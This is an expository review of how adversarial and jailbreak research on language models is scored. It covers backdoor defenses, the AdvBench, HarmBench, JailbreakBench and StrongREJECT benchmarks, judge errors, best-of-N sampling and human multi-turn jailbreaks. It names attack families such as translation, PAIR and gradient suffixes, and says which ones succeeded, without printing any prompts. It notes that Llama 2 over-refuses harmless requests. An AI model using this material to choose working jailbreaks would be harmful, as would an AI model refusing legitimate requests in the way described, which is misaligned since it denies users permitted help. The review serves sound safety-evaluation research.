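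Research papers avoid this difficulty because they start from unaltered images with known labels, which people using the model in practice don't have. Cullen and colleagues note that even a classifier that gives every input the same label can certify all its answers, however many are wrong.

They also warn that certificates can help an attacker. A certificate marks a region in which no successful change exists, so an attacker who sees it can search elsewhere. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. A certificate also covers only the kind of change assumed in its proof, which is usually a small Lp change and excludes, for example, a rotation.

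Cullen and colleagues worry that certification may offer "more security theater than actual security" if it makes users neglect other protections. They are criticizing how people interpret certificates. The mathematical guarantee still holds if the image arrives unaltered, the model labels it correctly and the attacker must stay within the radius, but a higher average radius does not establish those conditions.

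### Why backdoors need two numbers

An attacker who can interfere with training may insert a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a trigger. For example, a classifier could label any picture "airplane" if it has a small pattern in the corner, and otherwise work normally. For backdoors, the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor, whereas for jailbreaks it depends on a judge's decision about the model's response.

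A backdoor defense has to lower the attack success rate without making the model useless, so researchers also need to measure clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gets 95% of unaltered pictures right and gives 98% of triggered pictures the attacker's label. Replacing the classifier with random guesses would reduce both numbers to about 10%. Researchers who looked only at the attack success rate would consider this an excellent defense, while those who looked only at clean accuracy would prefer to leave the backdoor in place.

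*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025. About 65% of defenses at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. Some omissions may be reasonable, since a defense that only detects poisoned data or suspicious models can report how often it detects them. But most papers also did not discuss how their defense affects a model without a backdoor.

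The defenses were tested in settings as narrow as those of the pixel test. Over 73% were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The two most common attacks date from 2017, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how hard the attacks were to notice. The review's introduction says that researchers almost never test defenses against attackers who know about them, but the review itself reports such tests for about 58% of defenses.

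Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 published defenses, five attacks and three datasets. Many defenses worked on MNIST, but on ImageNet most either left the backdoor active or reduced clean accuracy to nearly zero. Only Metasift kept the average attack success rate at 1% or less with a clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, against an attack that leaves the training labels correct, Metasift stopped the backdoor only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Whether Metasift appears to work can therefore depend on which datasets a paper uses and whether it reports both attack success and clean accuracy.

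### Why one measure spread faster

Membership inference is the clearest case of research following a new measure. Balanced accuracy had made adjusting for each example's difficulty look like a step backwards, but by 2024 Das and colleagues were describing it as the state of the art. Researchers had already developed the idea by 2019, however, so the new measure helped an existing approach gain recognition. Other areas of computer security had also long measured performance at low false positive rates, as the new measure does.

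Switching to the new measure was easy because researchers could calculate it for any attack that gives each example a score. The 2021 paper also supplied LiRA, an attack with public code that beat earlier ones on both the old and new metrics. Researchers could have adopted LiRA just because it was stronger, so it is hard to separate the measure's influence from the attack's.

The alternatives to average certified radius are just as easy to calculate, because every evaluation already estimates $p$ for each image. But seven of the survey's ten claims of a best result would be harder to make if a method had to win at every radius. Researchers therefore have less reason to switch than they did in membership inference, where the new measure came with a stronger attack to build on.

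Clean accuracy was available to backdoor researchers from the start and takes little computing power to calculate, so they didn't need a new measure. Many papers still leave it out, which suggests that being well known and easy to calculate won't necessarily make a measure a requirement for publication. Harder tests can demand much more computing power, since training and attacking models on ImageNet takes far more than on CIFAR-10.

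In membership inference, too, researchers changed their experiments less than how they scored attacks. Twelve of the 13 attacks in the review by Jebreel and colleagues used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, including all four that reported results at very low false positive rates. These datasets contain public pictures of animals and vehicles, whose presence in a training set is not secret.

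## How did attack success rate come to dominate jailbreak research?

Jailbreak researchers depend on a judge to decide whether each attack succeeded, because they can't check it against a fact the way researchers who study membership inference and backdoors can. The field still adopted a single percentage, the attack success rate, and early papers often calculated it by searching each reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry".

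### An attacker without a budget

Image researchers needed a perturbation budget because a large enough change to a picture also changes the right answer. But a model should refuse to write a phishing email no matter how someone asks for it, so jailbreak researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, considered it an advantage that any input that makes a chatbot produce harmful content exposes a failure. Many earlier attacks on text models tried to fool classifiers, so the attacker could change a text only in ways that kept its true class. With chatbots, nobody has to argue about which changes are allowed. The team suspected that earlier attacks on chatbots had done badly partly because they kept changes small, a habit from classifier research that chatbot attacks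 didn't need.

Rando and colleagues see the same freedom as a loss. An L∞ limit of 8/255 was artificial, but it gave all attackers the same task, so researchers could compare their results. Without a limit, one attacker may add computer-generated gibberish to a request while another retrains the model. Some inputs, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied, produce harmful text without revealing any weakness. Without a fixed limit, researchers could still run the known attacks and count how often each one worked.

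### What AdvBench counted

Zou and colleagues had built a program that searches for text to add to a harmful request. To test it, they created AdvBench, two lists of roughly 500 items each. One list contains harmful passages, and the attack succeeds only if the model produces the passage word for word. The other contains instructions for harmful tasks, and the attack succeeds if the model makes a "reasonable attempt" at the task. The table compares their attack with AutoPrompt, the strongest earlier attack, on 100 items from each list.

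| Model | Attack | Exact passage | Reasonable attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% |
| Vicuna 7B | New attack | 88% | 99% |
| Llama 2 7B | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | New attack | 57% | 56% |

On Vicuna, the large difference between the two attacks nearly disappears under the looser standard. But that standard is closer to what a malicious user wants, since few people need a model to produce one exact sentence. In later papers, "AdvBench" usually refers to the list of instructions.

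Zou and colleagues wrote that recognizing a reasonable attempt might take human judgment. Researchers who wanted an automatic score used a simpler rule that counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals. Nguyen and colleagues trace this rule to the same paper. It takes almost no effort to apply and gives everyone the same result. It is also close to the attack's objective, which was to make the model start its reply by agreeing. *HarmBench* found that several papers had scored a method with the same measure the method optimized, and warned that this can lead to substantial gaming.

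### What the score rewarded

Under this rule, a nonsensical reply counts as a full success. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared refusal matching with reference labels for 300 replies, including 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. Three experts voted on the labels for the other 200. Refusal matching agreed with the reference labels only 56% of the time, and it counted 64.2% of the harmless replies as successful attacks.

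Translation attacks, which put a request into a less widely used language, are an example. Nguyen and colleagues saw the success rate of these attacks fall sharply under a stricter judge. They then reviewed 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

The cheapest experiments were also narrow. An automatic attack can work through hundreds of requests without paying anyone, but attacks that use gradients need a model whose weights are public. *HarmBench* put the running time of Zou and colleagues' attack at 20 minutes per test prompt on one high-end chip, for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a hundred prompts would take about 33 hours, and larger models would take longer. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) observe that the common test sets consist of short English requests that allow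 only one reply.

These are descriptions by people in the field, not counts of papers. The nearest thing to a count is a table in *HarmBench* that lists ten papers on automated attacks. Those papers used nine different test setups and rarely compared the same attacks. A new attack could therefore have a higher reported success rate than an older one even if no one had tested both under the same conditions. Most earlier test sets also contained fewer than 100 distinct requests.

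Cost and access to models are probably the main reasons researchers used narrow tests. The metric didn't require them to, since they can calculate a success rate just as well for a long conversation in Zulu. But cheap and expensive tests both produce a percentage, and that percentage doesn't account for how hard the test was.

### Shared requests and shared judges

*HarmBench*, published in February 2024, tried to make attacks comparable. It has 510 harmful requests, 110 of them with an image, and its team ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. Earlier papers had not standardized the length of the model's reply, which the team found could change the success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the length and replaced the list of refusal phrases with a language model trained to judge replies. They also tested judges on difficult cases, such as a reply that refuses at first and then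 does what the attacker asked.

Some *HarmBench* requests come with background material, such as a profile of the person an email should deceive. An attacker gains little by breaking a model to get something a search engine would have found. In a small check, one team member used Google to look for answers to 20 requests from each of several test sets, and found them for half of the AdvBench requests but for none of the *HarmBench* requests with background material.

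In the larger comparison, no attack worked well on every model, and no model resisted every attack. Larger models weren't harder to break than smaller ones from the same family, although earlier work had suggested they would be.

The team also used the attack from Zou and colleagues for adversarial training. The attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust models in the comparison. But the training helped less against attacks that worked differently. Similarly, image classifiers trained against one kind of change had gained little against others.

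JailbreakBench followed two months later. Five of its twelve creators had worked on the image ranking RobustBench, and they built JailbreakBench's public ranking from RobustBench's code. The benchmark has 100 harmful requests, about half of them new. Its judge is Llama 3 70B, which agreed with the reference labels on 90.7% of 300 replies. Researchers may not use this judge in their attacks or defenses, a rule meant to keep them from fitting their methods to it. They also submit the prompts their attacks produced so that others can check the results.

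Chao and colleagues could not carry over an important feature of RobustBench, which gives every model in a ranking the same perturbation budget. They accept attacks that have different kinds of access to the model and add text of any length. They first tested defenses with prompts that had worked on the undefended model, and acknowledged that this was possibly the simplest kind of test and that an attack designed for the defense might do better.

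Chao and colleagues paired each harmful request in JailbreakBench with a harmless one on the same topic, because a model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. Three of the four attacks in the benchmark's first ranking succeeded at most 3% of the time against Llama 2, but at least 69% against Vicuna. Some of Llama 2's apparent robustness may come from refusing too much. Chao and colleagues treat the harmless requests only as a quick check, because some are borderline cases that companies might handle differently.

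A common benchmark makes results comparable only among papers that use it. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded against Llama 2 7B 56% of the time in the original paper, 31.8% in HarmBench and 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues, who created JailbreakBench, think their lower figures are mainly due to harder requests and a stricter judge.

### Scoring how useful an answer is

*HarmBench* counts an attack as successful if the model clearly attempts the harmful task. If someone asks for malicious software and the model writes code that doesn't work, the attack still counts. The purpose was to measure a model's safety training separately from its ability.

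In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure what the attacker gains. They had tried to reproduce a paper that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests in Scots Gaelic. That paper's example was a shortened reply that appeared to contain bomb-making instructions, but the full replies they got were generally empty or incoherent.

The StrongREJECT benchmark has 313 requests in six categories that the major AI companies all prohibit. Each request has a factual answer, and a person with internet access could write a good one within an hour, so evaluators can tell whether a reply is any good. AdvBench was compiled less carefully. Of its 520 instructions, 24 ask how to make a bomb, and one seems to be based on the mistaken idea that eco-terrorism means terrorism against the environment.

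A language model reads each reply and decides whether it is a refusal. It also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores zero. If a model agrees to help but writes a vague, fairly plausible paragraph, the reply might get 1 for specificity and 3 for how convincing it is. Those ratings are rescaled to 0 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.25. Refusal matching would count the same reply as a complete success.

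To test the scoring, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models, covering 17 kinds of jailbreak. The table compares some of the automatic judges with these ratings. A bias of 0.48 means a judge's scores were 0.48 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge ranked the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order as the human ratings and −1 means the reverse order.

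| Judge | Bias | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| A language model that looks for refusals | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 rating how harmful a reply is | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's content filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| *HarmBench* judge | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT formula | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The negative ranking scores are more serious than the inflated averages because they show that refusal matching tended to rank worse attacks above better ones. If it had overstated every attack equally, researchers could still have used it to find the best one.

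Souly and colleagues found a likely reason: jailbreaks often make models less capable. They tested 37 kinds of jailbreak on a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and added the same jailbreaks to ordinary test questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that prevented the most refusals also tended to produce worse answers. Researchers who choose attacks by counting refusals may therefore favor those that most degrade the answers.

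Most of the 37 jailbreaks scored far below their published success rates, and only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. The models were still vulnerable, though. An attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best reply to each request would have scored 0.95.

The choice between HarmBench and StrongREJECT depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A developer testing whether safety training failed should count malicious code as a successful attack even if the code is broken, because a more capable model might have written a working version. Someone estimating the harm a current model could do should not give broken code full credit. The HarmBench judge was nearly as accurate as StrongREJECT when compared with human ratings, so the two definitions may often agree in practice.

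### When people did the attacking

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested whether a low success rate for automated attacks meant that human attackers would fail too. They used 240 requests from *HarmBench* and four defenses on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each request, up to three experienced testers had 30 minutes each to get a harmful answer through an ordinary chat window. The testers could take as many turns as they liked, while each of the six automated attacks had to succeed in one turn.

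People had a higher success rate than every automated attack on all four defenses. On the three defenses with public weights, Li and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the six automated attacks worked. The human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this combined rate. On the fourth defense, Cygnet, people succeeded 70.4% of the time, while its original paper reported 0% for automated attacks. Li and colleagues couldn't run the automated attacks on Cygnet, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

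The usual score, the success rate of automated attacks, also gave a misleading ranking. Cygnet resisted these attacks better than a related defense called RR, but human testers broke Cygnet more often.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the longer conversations. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, but the testers were also experienced and could retry and adjust how random the model's answers were. A group of people limited to one turn would have helped separate these causes. But the test was conservative in some ways. Human reviewers and a language model checked the reported successes, and the testers had no access to the models' internals, unlike two of the automated attacks.

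An early sign of the gap had appeared in the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. When their attack failed on requests to GPT-3.5, one team member spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and succeeded with nearly all of them. Zou and colleagues still predicted that automated attacks might make many defenses inadequate because they are faster and more effective than manual ones. Researchers had good reason to prefer automation, since human testing costs orders of magnitude more, according to Li and colleagues. But automated testing of these defenses seriously underestimated what a person could do in half an hour.

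### How much of a difference is noise?

Even with a good judge and a strong attack, small test sets make results uncertain, and few papers report this uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. With the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, the interval for a 50% result would be about 40% to 60%. Common test sets have 100 to 500 requests, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of those, often without explaining the selection.

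Seemingly minor programming choices also affect the success rate. The team ran the attack from Zou and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B with several setups that a careful researcher might use. Success rates ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as how the software formatted the conversation and how precisely it stored the model's weights. When the team left out the standard instructions that come before the user's message, the rate fell to 47%. A reader comparing two papers could easily mistake differences of this size for progress.

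A judge can make larger errors on some attacks than on others. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on more than five million replies and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks. They recommend reporting results from several judges and checking a sample of perhaps 100 replies by hand. They also want defense papers to report how often a model refuses harmless requests, which few do.

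Their paper includes a defense of current practice. Small test sets let university researchers try ideas quickly, and a large enough effect will show up even in 50 requests. Other fields have also made progress with flawed measures. In image generation, pictures improved rapidly while researchers criticized the standard metrics. This is a reasonable argument for using a small test to discover a new attack, but it is much weaker when a paper claims that its defense is a few points better than another.

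Shared software could reduce this noise, and the same group later released the AdversariaLLM toolbox. But Beyer and colleagues say many researchers still write their own code because existing toolboxes are often unreliable or hard to adapt. Maintaining toolboxes also earns little academic credit, so researchers have more reason to publish a new attack than to maintain the code for an old one.

### What 2026 papers use

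The shared benchmarks have become reference points but have not fully replaced the older tests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as a standardized benchmark that is especially useful for developing attacks and defenses together. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges on two sets of human-labeled replies. The requests for one set came from JailbreakBench and another collection, JailbreakRadar. But the replies came from Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they give little direct evidence of how well the judges would assess replies from current models.

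AdvBench is also still in use. In their 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues used 50 of its requests and three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights to study how scoring affects the results. A familiar test is a sensible choice for that purpose. They also scored the replies with StrongREJECT's criteria, so studies that use AdvBench don't necessarily rely on an old definition of success. These papers are examples and can't show how common each benchmark is across the field.

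Researchers have plenty of material for larger tests. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) gathered 445,752 jailbreak prompts and more than a million harmless ones, with the jailbreak prompts coming from 48 sources. However, a fixed collection can't test a defense against new attacks.

Work on a common standard continues. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sets out a procedure for the whole test, from designing the experiment to grading replies. It does so because choices unrelated to the attacks could influence the results, making it hard to tell whether a system is more robust or was tested differently.

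## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Testing every attack with the same requests and the same judge makes a comparison fairer, but the success rates may still not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

They explain the problem with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the usual treatment. These percentages describe the people in the trial, but doctors use them to estimate survival among future patients. The comparison would be invalid if the trial had counted survival after two years for the new drug and three years for the usual treatment. Adding more patients wouldn't help, because the two percentages would still estimate different things.

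### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate is an estimate in the same way. Four choices determine what it estimates, and any of them can make a comparison misleading.

| Choice | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Goals: the kinds of harmful request the test represents | One rate covers requests about crime, the other requests about adult content |
| Conditions: what the attacker can see and do, and how the model is set up | One attacker has the model's weights, the other can only send messages |
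| Success criterion: what a reply must contain to count | One rate counts any reply that isn't a refusal, the other only useful answers |
| Combination of attempts | One rate counts a single reply, the other the best of several hundred |

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the two underlying quantities are worth comparing for the claim in question. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival fails this requirement. The second is measurement validity, which means each measured rate is a good estimate of its own quantity. A trial that recorded some dead patients as alive would fail this one. A confidence interval doesn't reveal either problem, because it only accounts for chance in which patients or requests were sampled.

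Results from identical procedures aren't always comparable. If a developer trains a model on a benchmark's questions after a first run, a second run no longer measures the same thing. A valid comparison can also use different procedures. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French, but it can apply the same definition of toxic speech to both.

### One attempt or 392

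The clearest mismatches come from how papers combine attempts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If each attempt at a request has probability $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, then all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

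$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392, even though the attack itself is the same.

In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They tried 49 settings and collected eight replies with each, for a total of 392 replies per request. A scoring model chose the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it had succeeded. For comparison, they ran the attack from Zou and colleagues for 500 steps and generated one reply to the final prompt. On Llama 2 13B, their attack succeeded on 89% of requests and the Zou attack on 31%, and they concluded that theirs was more effective.

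The attack with 392 replies may be stronger than its rival, but these success rates can't establish that. A request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time would nearly always count as a success for the attack with 392 replies and almost never for the attack with one. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 prompts that the rival attack produced along the way and counting a success if any of them works.

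They also repeated part of the experiment, collecting 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting. On Llama 2 13B, the success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests, while raising others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a small chance per reply makes at least one success in 49 replies likely. The original paper had claimed that some settings make models more vulnerable, but for Llama 2 13B, most of the effect came from counting the best of many replies. The smaller Llama 2 7B did show a clearer rise for single replies.

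Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. They gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but sent the unaltered requests, their baseline, only once. On Llama 2 7B, 31% of the unaltered requests succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

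The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap between them means little. The repeated requests also used a temperature of 2.0, twice the highest value in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Text generated at that temperature can be incoherent, and a judge may mistake some of it for a harmful answer. Even so, a paper that counts the best of 50 attempts for its jailbreak should do the same for the plain request.

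### Why equal attempts don't settle the ranking

The formula applies to one request at a time, and using the average success rate across requests as $p$ can give a badly wrong result. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 10% of single attempts. The first has a 10% chance on every request, while the second always works on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. After 20 attempts per request, the first has succeeded on 88% of requests and the second on 10%.

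Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can depend on the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that makes random changes to the text did worse than ADV-LLM on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. How fast a success rate grows with more attempts depends largely on how many requests have a near-zero chance of success.

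He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target model and found a similar reversal on Llama 3.1 8B. With five calls, TAP, which uses a second language model to improve its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests. Best-of-N, which repeatedly makes random changes to the text, succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N did better, at 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. Giving attacks the same number of calls makes the comparison fair, but the ranking holds only for that number.

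Calls to the target model are easy to count, even when it is a company's private model, and they matter to a real attacker because the company may block an account that sends too many suspicious requests. But the number of calls doesn't measure all the computation an attack uses. The attack that needed the fewest calls to the target, an average of 3.9, also made many calls to the attacker's own model to prepare those requests.

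Papers can also differ in how they combine results from different versions of one attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested three versions of an attack called PAIR on Mistral 7B with the same 100 requests. The best version alone succeeded on 69 requests, but an attacker who tried all three would have succeeded on 88. Researchers have used the term "Top-1" for both ways of counting.

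### Requests that nobody needs to refuse

A success rate can also be invalid because the requests aren't harmful. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy. Complying would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly be allowed for two, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the ten ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving it enough detail to do it.

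Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded more often on political activities than on any other topic, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's ban. If most of the requests don't clearly ask for anything forbidden, a high rate is poor evidence that the models were unsafe. Comparing topics is risky even when every request is harmful, because the requests chosen for one topic may be easier to get answered. Such comparisons would make more sense if each topic's requests were a fair sample of what people ask a model in practice.

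### How an accurate judge can favour one system

Suppose now that the requests are sound and both systems get the same number of attempts. The judge can still create a difference that doesn't exist. If α is the true success rate, the judge's measured rate will on average be

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognizes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both.

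| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successes the judge recognizes (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures the judge counts as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between their attack success rates. For example, 50 of 100 attacks might succeed on each of systems A and B. On A, the judge recognizes 38 of the successes and wrongly accepts 8 of the failures, so the measured rate is 46%. On B, it recognizes 45 successes and wrongly accepts 15 failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, but most of its mistakes lower the rate on A and raise it on B. Readers can't rule this out if a paper reports only the judge's overall accuracy.

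In one jailbreak paper, the judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harmful content, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Two judges in the paper also disagreed about which of two other models was more vulnerable. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge gave 64% and 36%.

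Wan and colleagues tested the effect directly by giving eight judges the same replies. They ran the attack from Zou and colleagues on two Llama models with all 520 AdvBench instructions, and one team member labelled the replies by hand.

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| *HarmBench* judge | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's content filter | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 could look safer under the *HarmBench* judge but less safe under OpenAI's filter. The *HarmBench* judge missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI's filter flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that humans had not labeled as successful attacks, and 32 of those appear to be refusals. Many of them mentioned bombs or weapons, which was apparently enough to trigger the filter.

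The other six judges scored the two models within one percentage point of each other, and the gap from the *HarmBench* judge could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. Large differences were much more consistent across judges. A second attack, which alters the model's internal signals to stop it from refusing, was more successful by at least 58 percentage points on all eight judges' scores.

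### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A, so the false difference disappears.

People have to label a sample of replies by hand to find the error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one system's error rates for another can make a comparison misleading. Applying system B's error rates to system A, for example, would give A a corrected rate of (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 27%, and widen the false gap between the systems from 14 to 23 percentage points. In one of Fiedler's experiments, where judges marked answers to biology questions, a shared correction put the wrong model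 ahead with high confidence.

Those experiments used ordinary exam questions, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks. Researchers need a labelled sample for each model they compare, and for each attack if the attacks produce different kinds of replies. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each, which they say jailbreak studies rarely do.

### More attempts mean more false alarms

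A judge's mistakes matter more when an attack gets many attempts, because one wrongly accepted reply is enough to count the whole request as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, with independent mistakes, would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts each, even if every attempt had failed. A judge that scores very well on single replies can therefore be unsuitable for scoring the best of 50.

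*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found signs of this with Best-of-N, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. Best-of-N had the highest success rate in one comparison of attacks, but the lowest after a correction that multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people agreed were harmful.

The correction is rough because it ignores harmful replies that the judge missed. It also discounts requests with several flagged replies too heavily, since only one of those replies has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. The title refers to the judges' accuracy, which was close to chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. But people had labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that are easy to classify, so the judges' accuracy on all replies should be much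 higher.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Several of these problems appear in one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, who ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests for each model. They scored the results with a search for refusal phrases, with a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers, and with a larger Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. The table shows each attack's average success rate over the three models.

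| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less widely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Science-fiction scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Added text found with gradients (Zou and colleagues) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
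| Prompts evolved by a genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation ranks first among the attacks when success is judged by refusal phrases or the classifier, but last when it is judged by Qwen3. The classifier gives translation a much higher success rate than Qwen3 does and the science-fiction scenario a much lower one, so the judges differ in more than strictness. The table has no human labels for the individual replies, so it can't show which judge is right. The model ranking varied less across judges than the attack ranking did, and Vicuna was the most vulnerable on average according to all three.

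The team then changed how many replies two attacks on Vicuna could use, with Qwen3 as the judge. In the main experiment, the science-fiction attack had one reply per request and scored 32%, while the rewriting attack had up to 25 and scored 64%. With a limit of five replies each, the science-fiction attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack was also cut from five searches to one, so we can't tell how much of its drop came from having fewer replies.

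In another test, the team sent each of the 50 unaltered requests 100 times to Llama 2, using their software's default temperature of 0.8 rather than the extreme setting behind the 83% result. With a single reply, none of the requests had succeeded according to any judge. With 100 replies, the success rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. If that figure is roughly right, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing when the request is repeated.

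The study used only 50 requests and three small models, and the team didn't repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary by chance. They therefore don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. The drop for translation is too large to be due to chance, but chance may explain some of the smaller gaps in the table. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting, and the same model was used to help create the persuasion and PAIR attacks, so its judgments may be biased in their favour.

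### Which published conclusions are in doubt?

Claims that a sophisticated attack beats a simple one are especially open to doubt, because papers often give the simple attack fewer attempts. When He and colleagues allowed each attack 100 calls, the simple Best-of-N attack averaged 81.3% across five models, higher than six of the seven attacks that use a second language model. But their judge also had up to 100 chances per request to mistake a failed attempt for a success, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that Best-of-N gains a lot from such mistakes. People therefore need to check its high score before anyone concludes that the more complex attacks are a waste of effort.

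A gap of a few points between two models' attack success rates could come entirely from the judge's errors, so a claim that one model is safer is in doubt when the gap is small and the paper doesn't report those errors for each model. The same applies to claims about defenses that change how a model writes, because a change in style can make the judge more or less likely to flag a reply.

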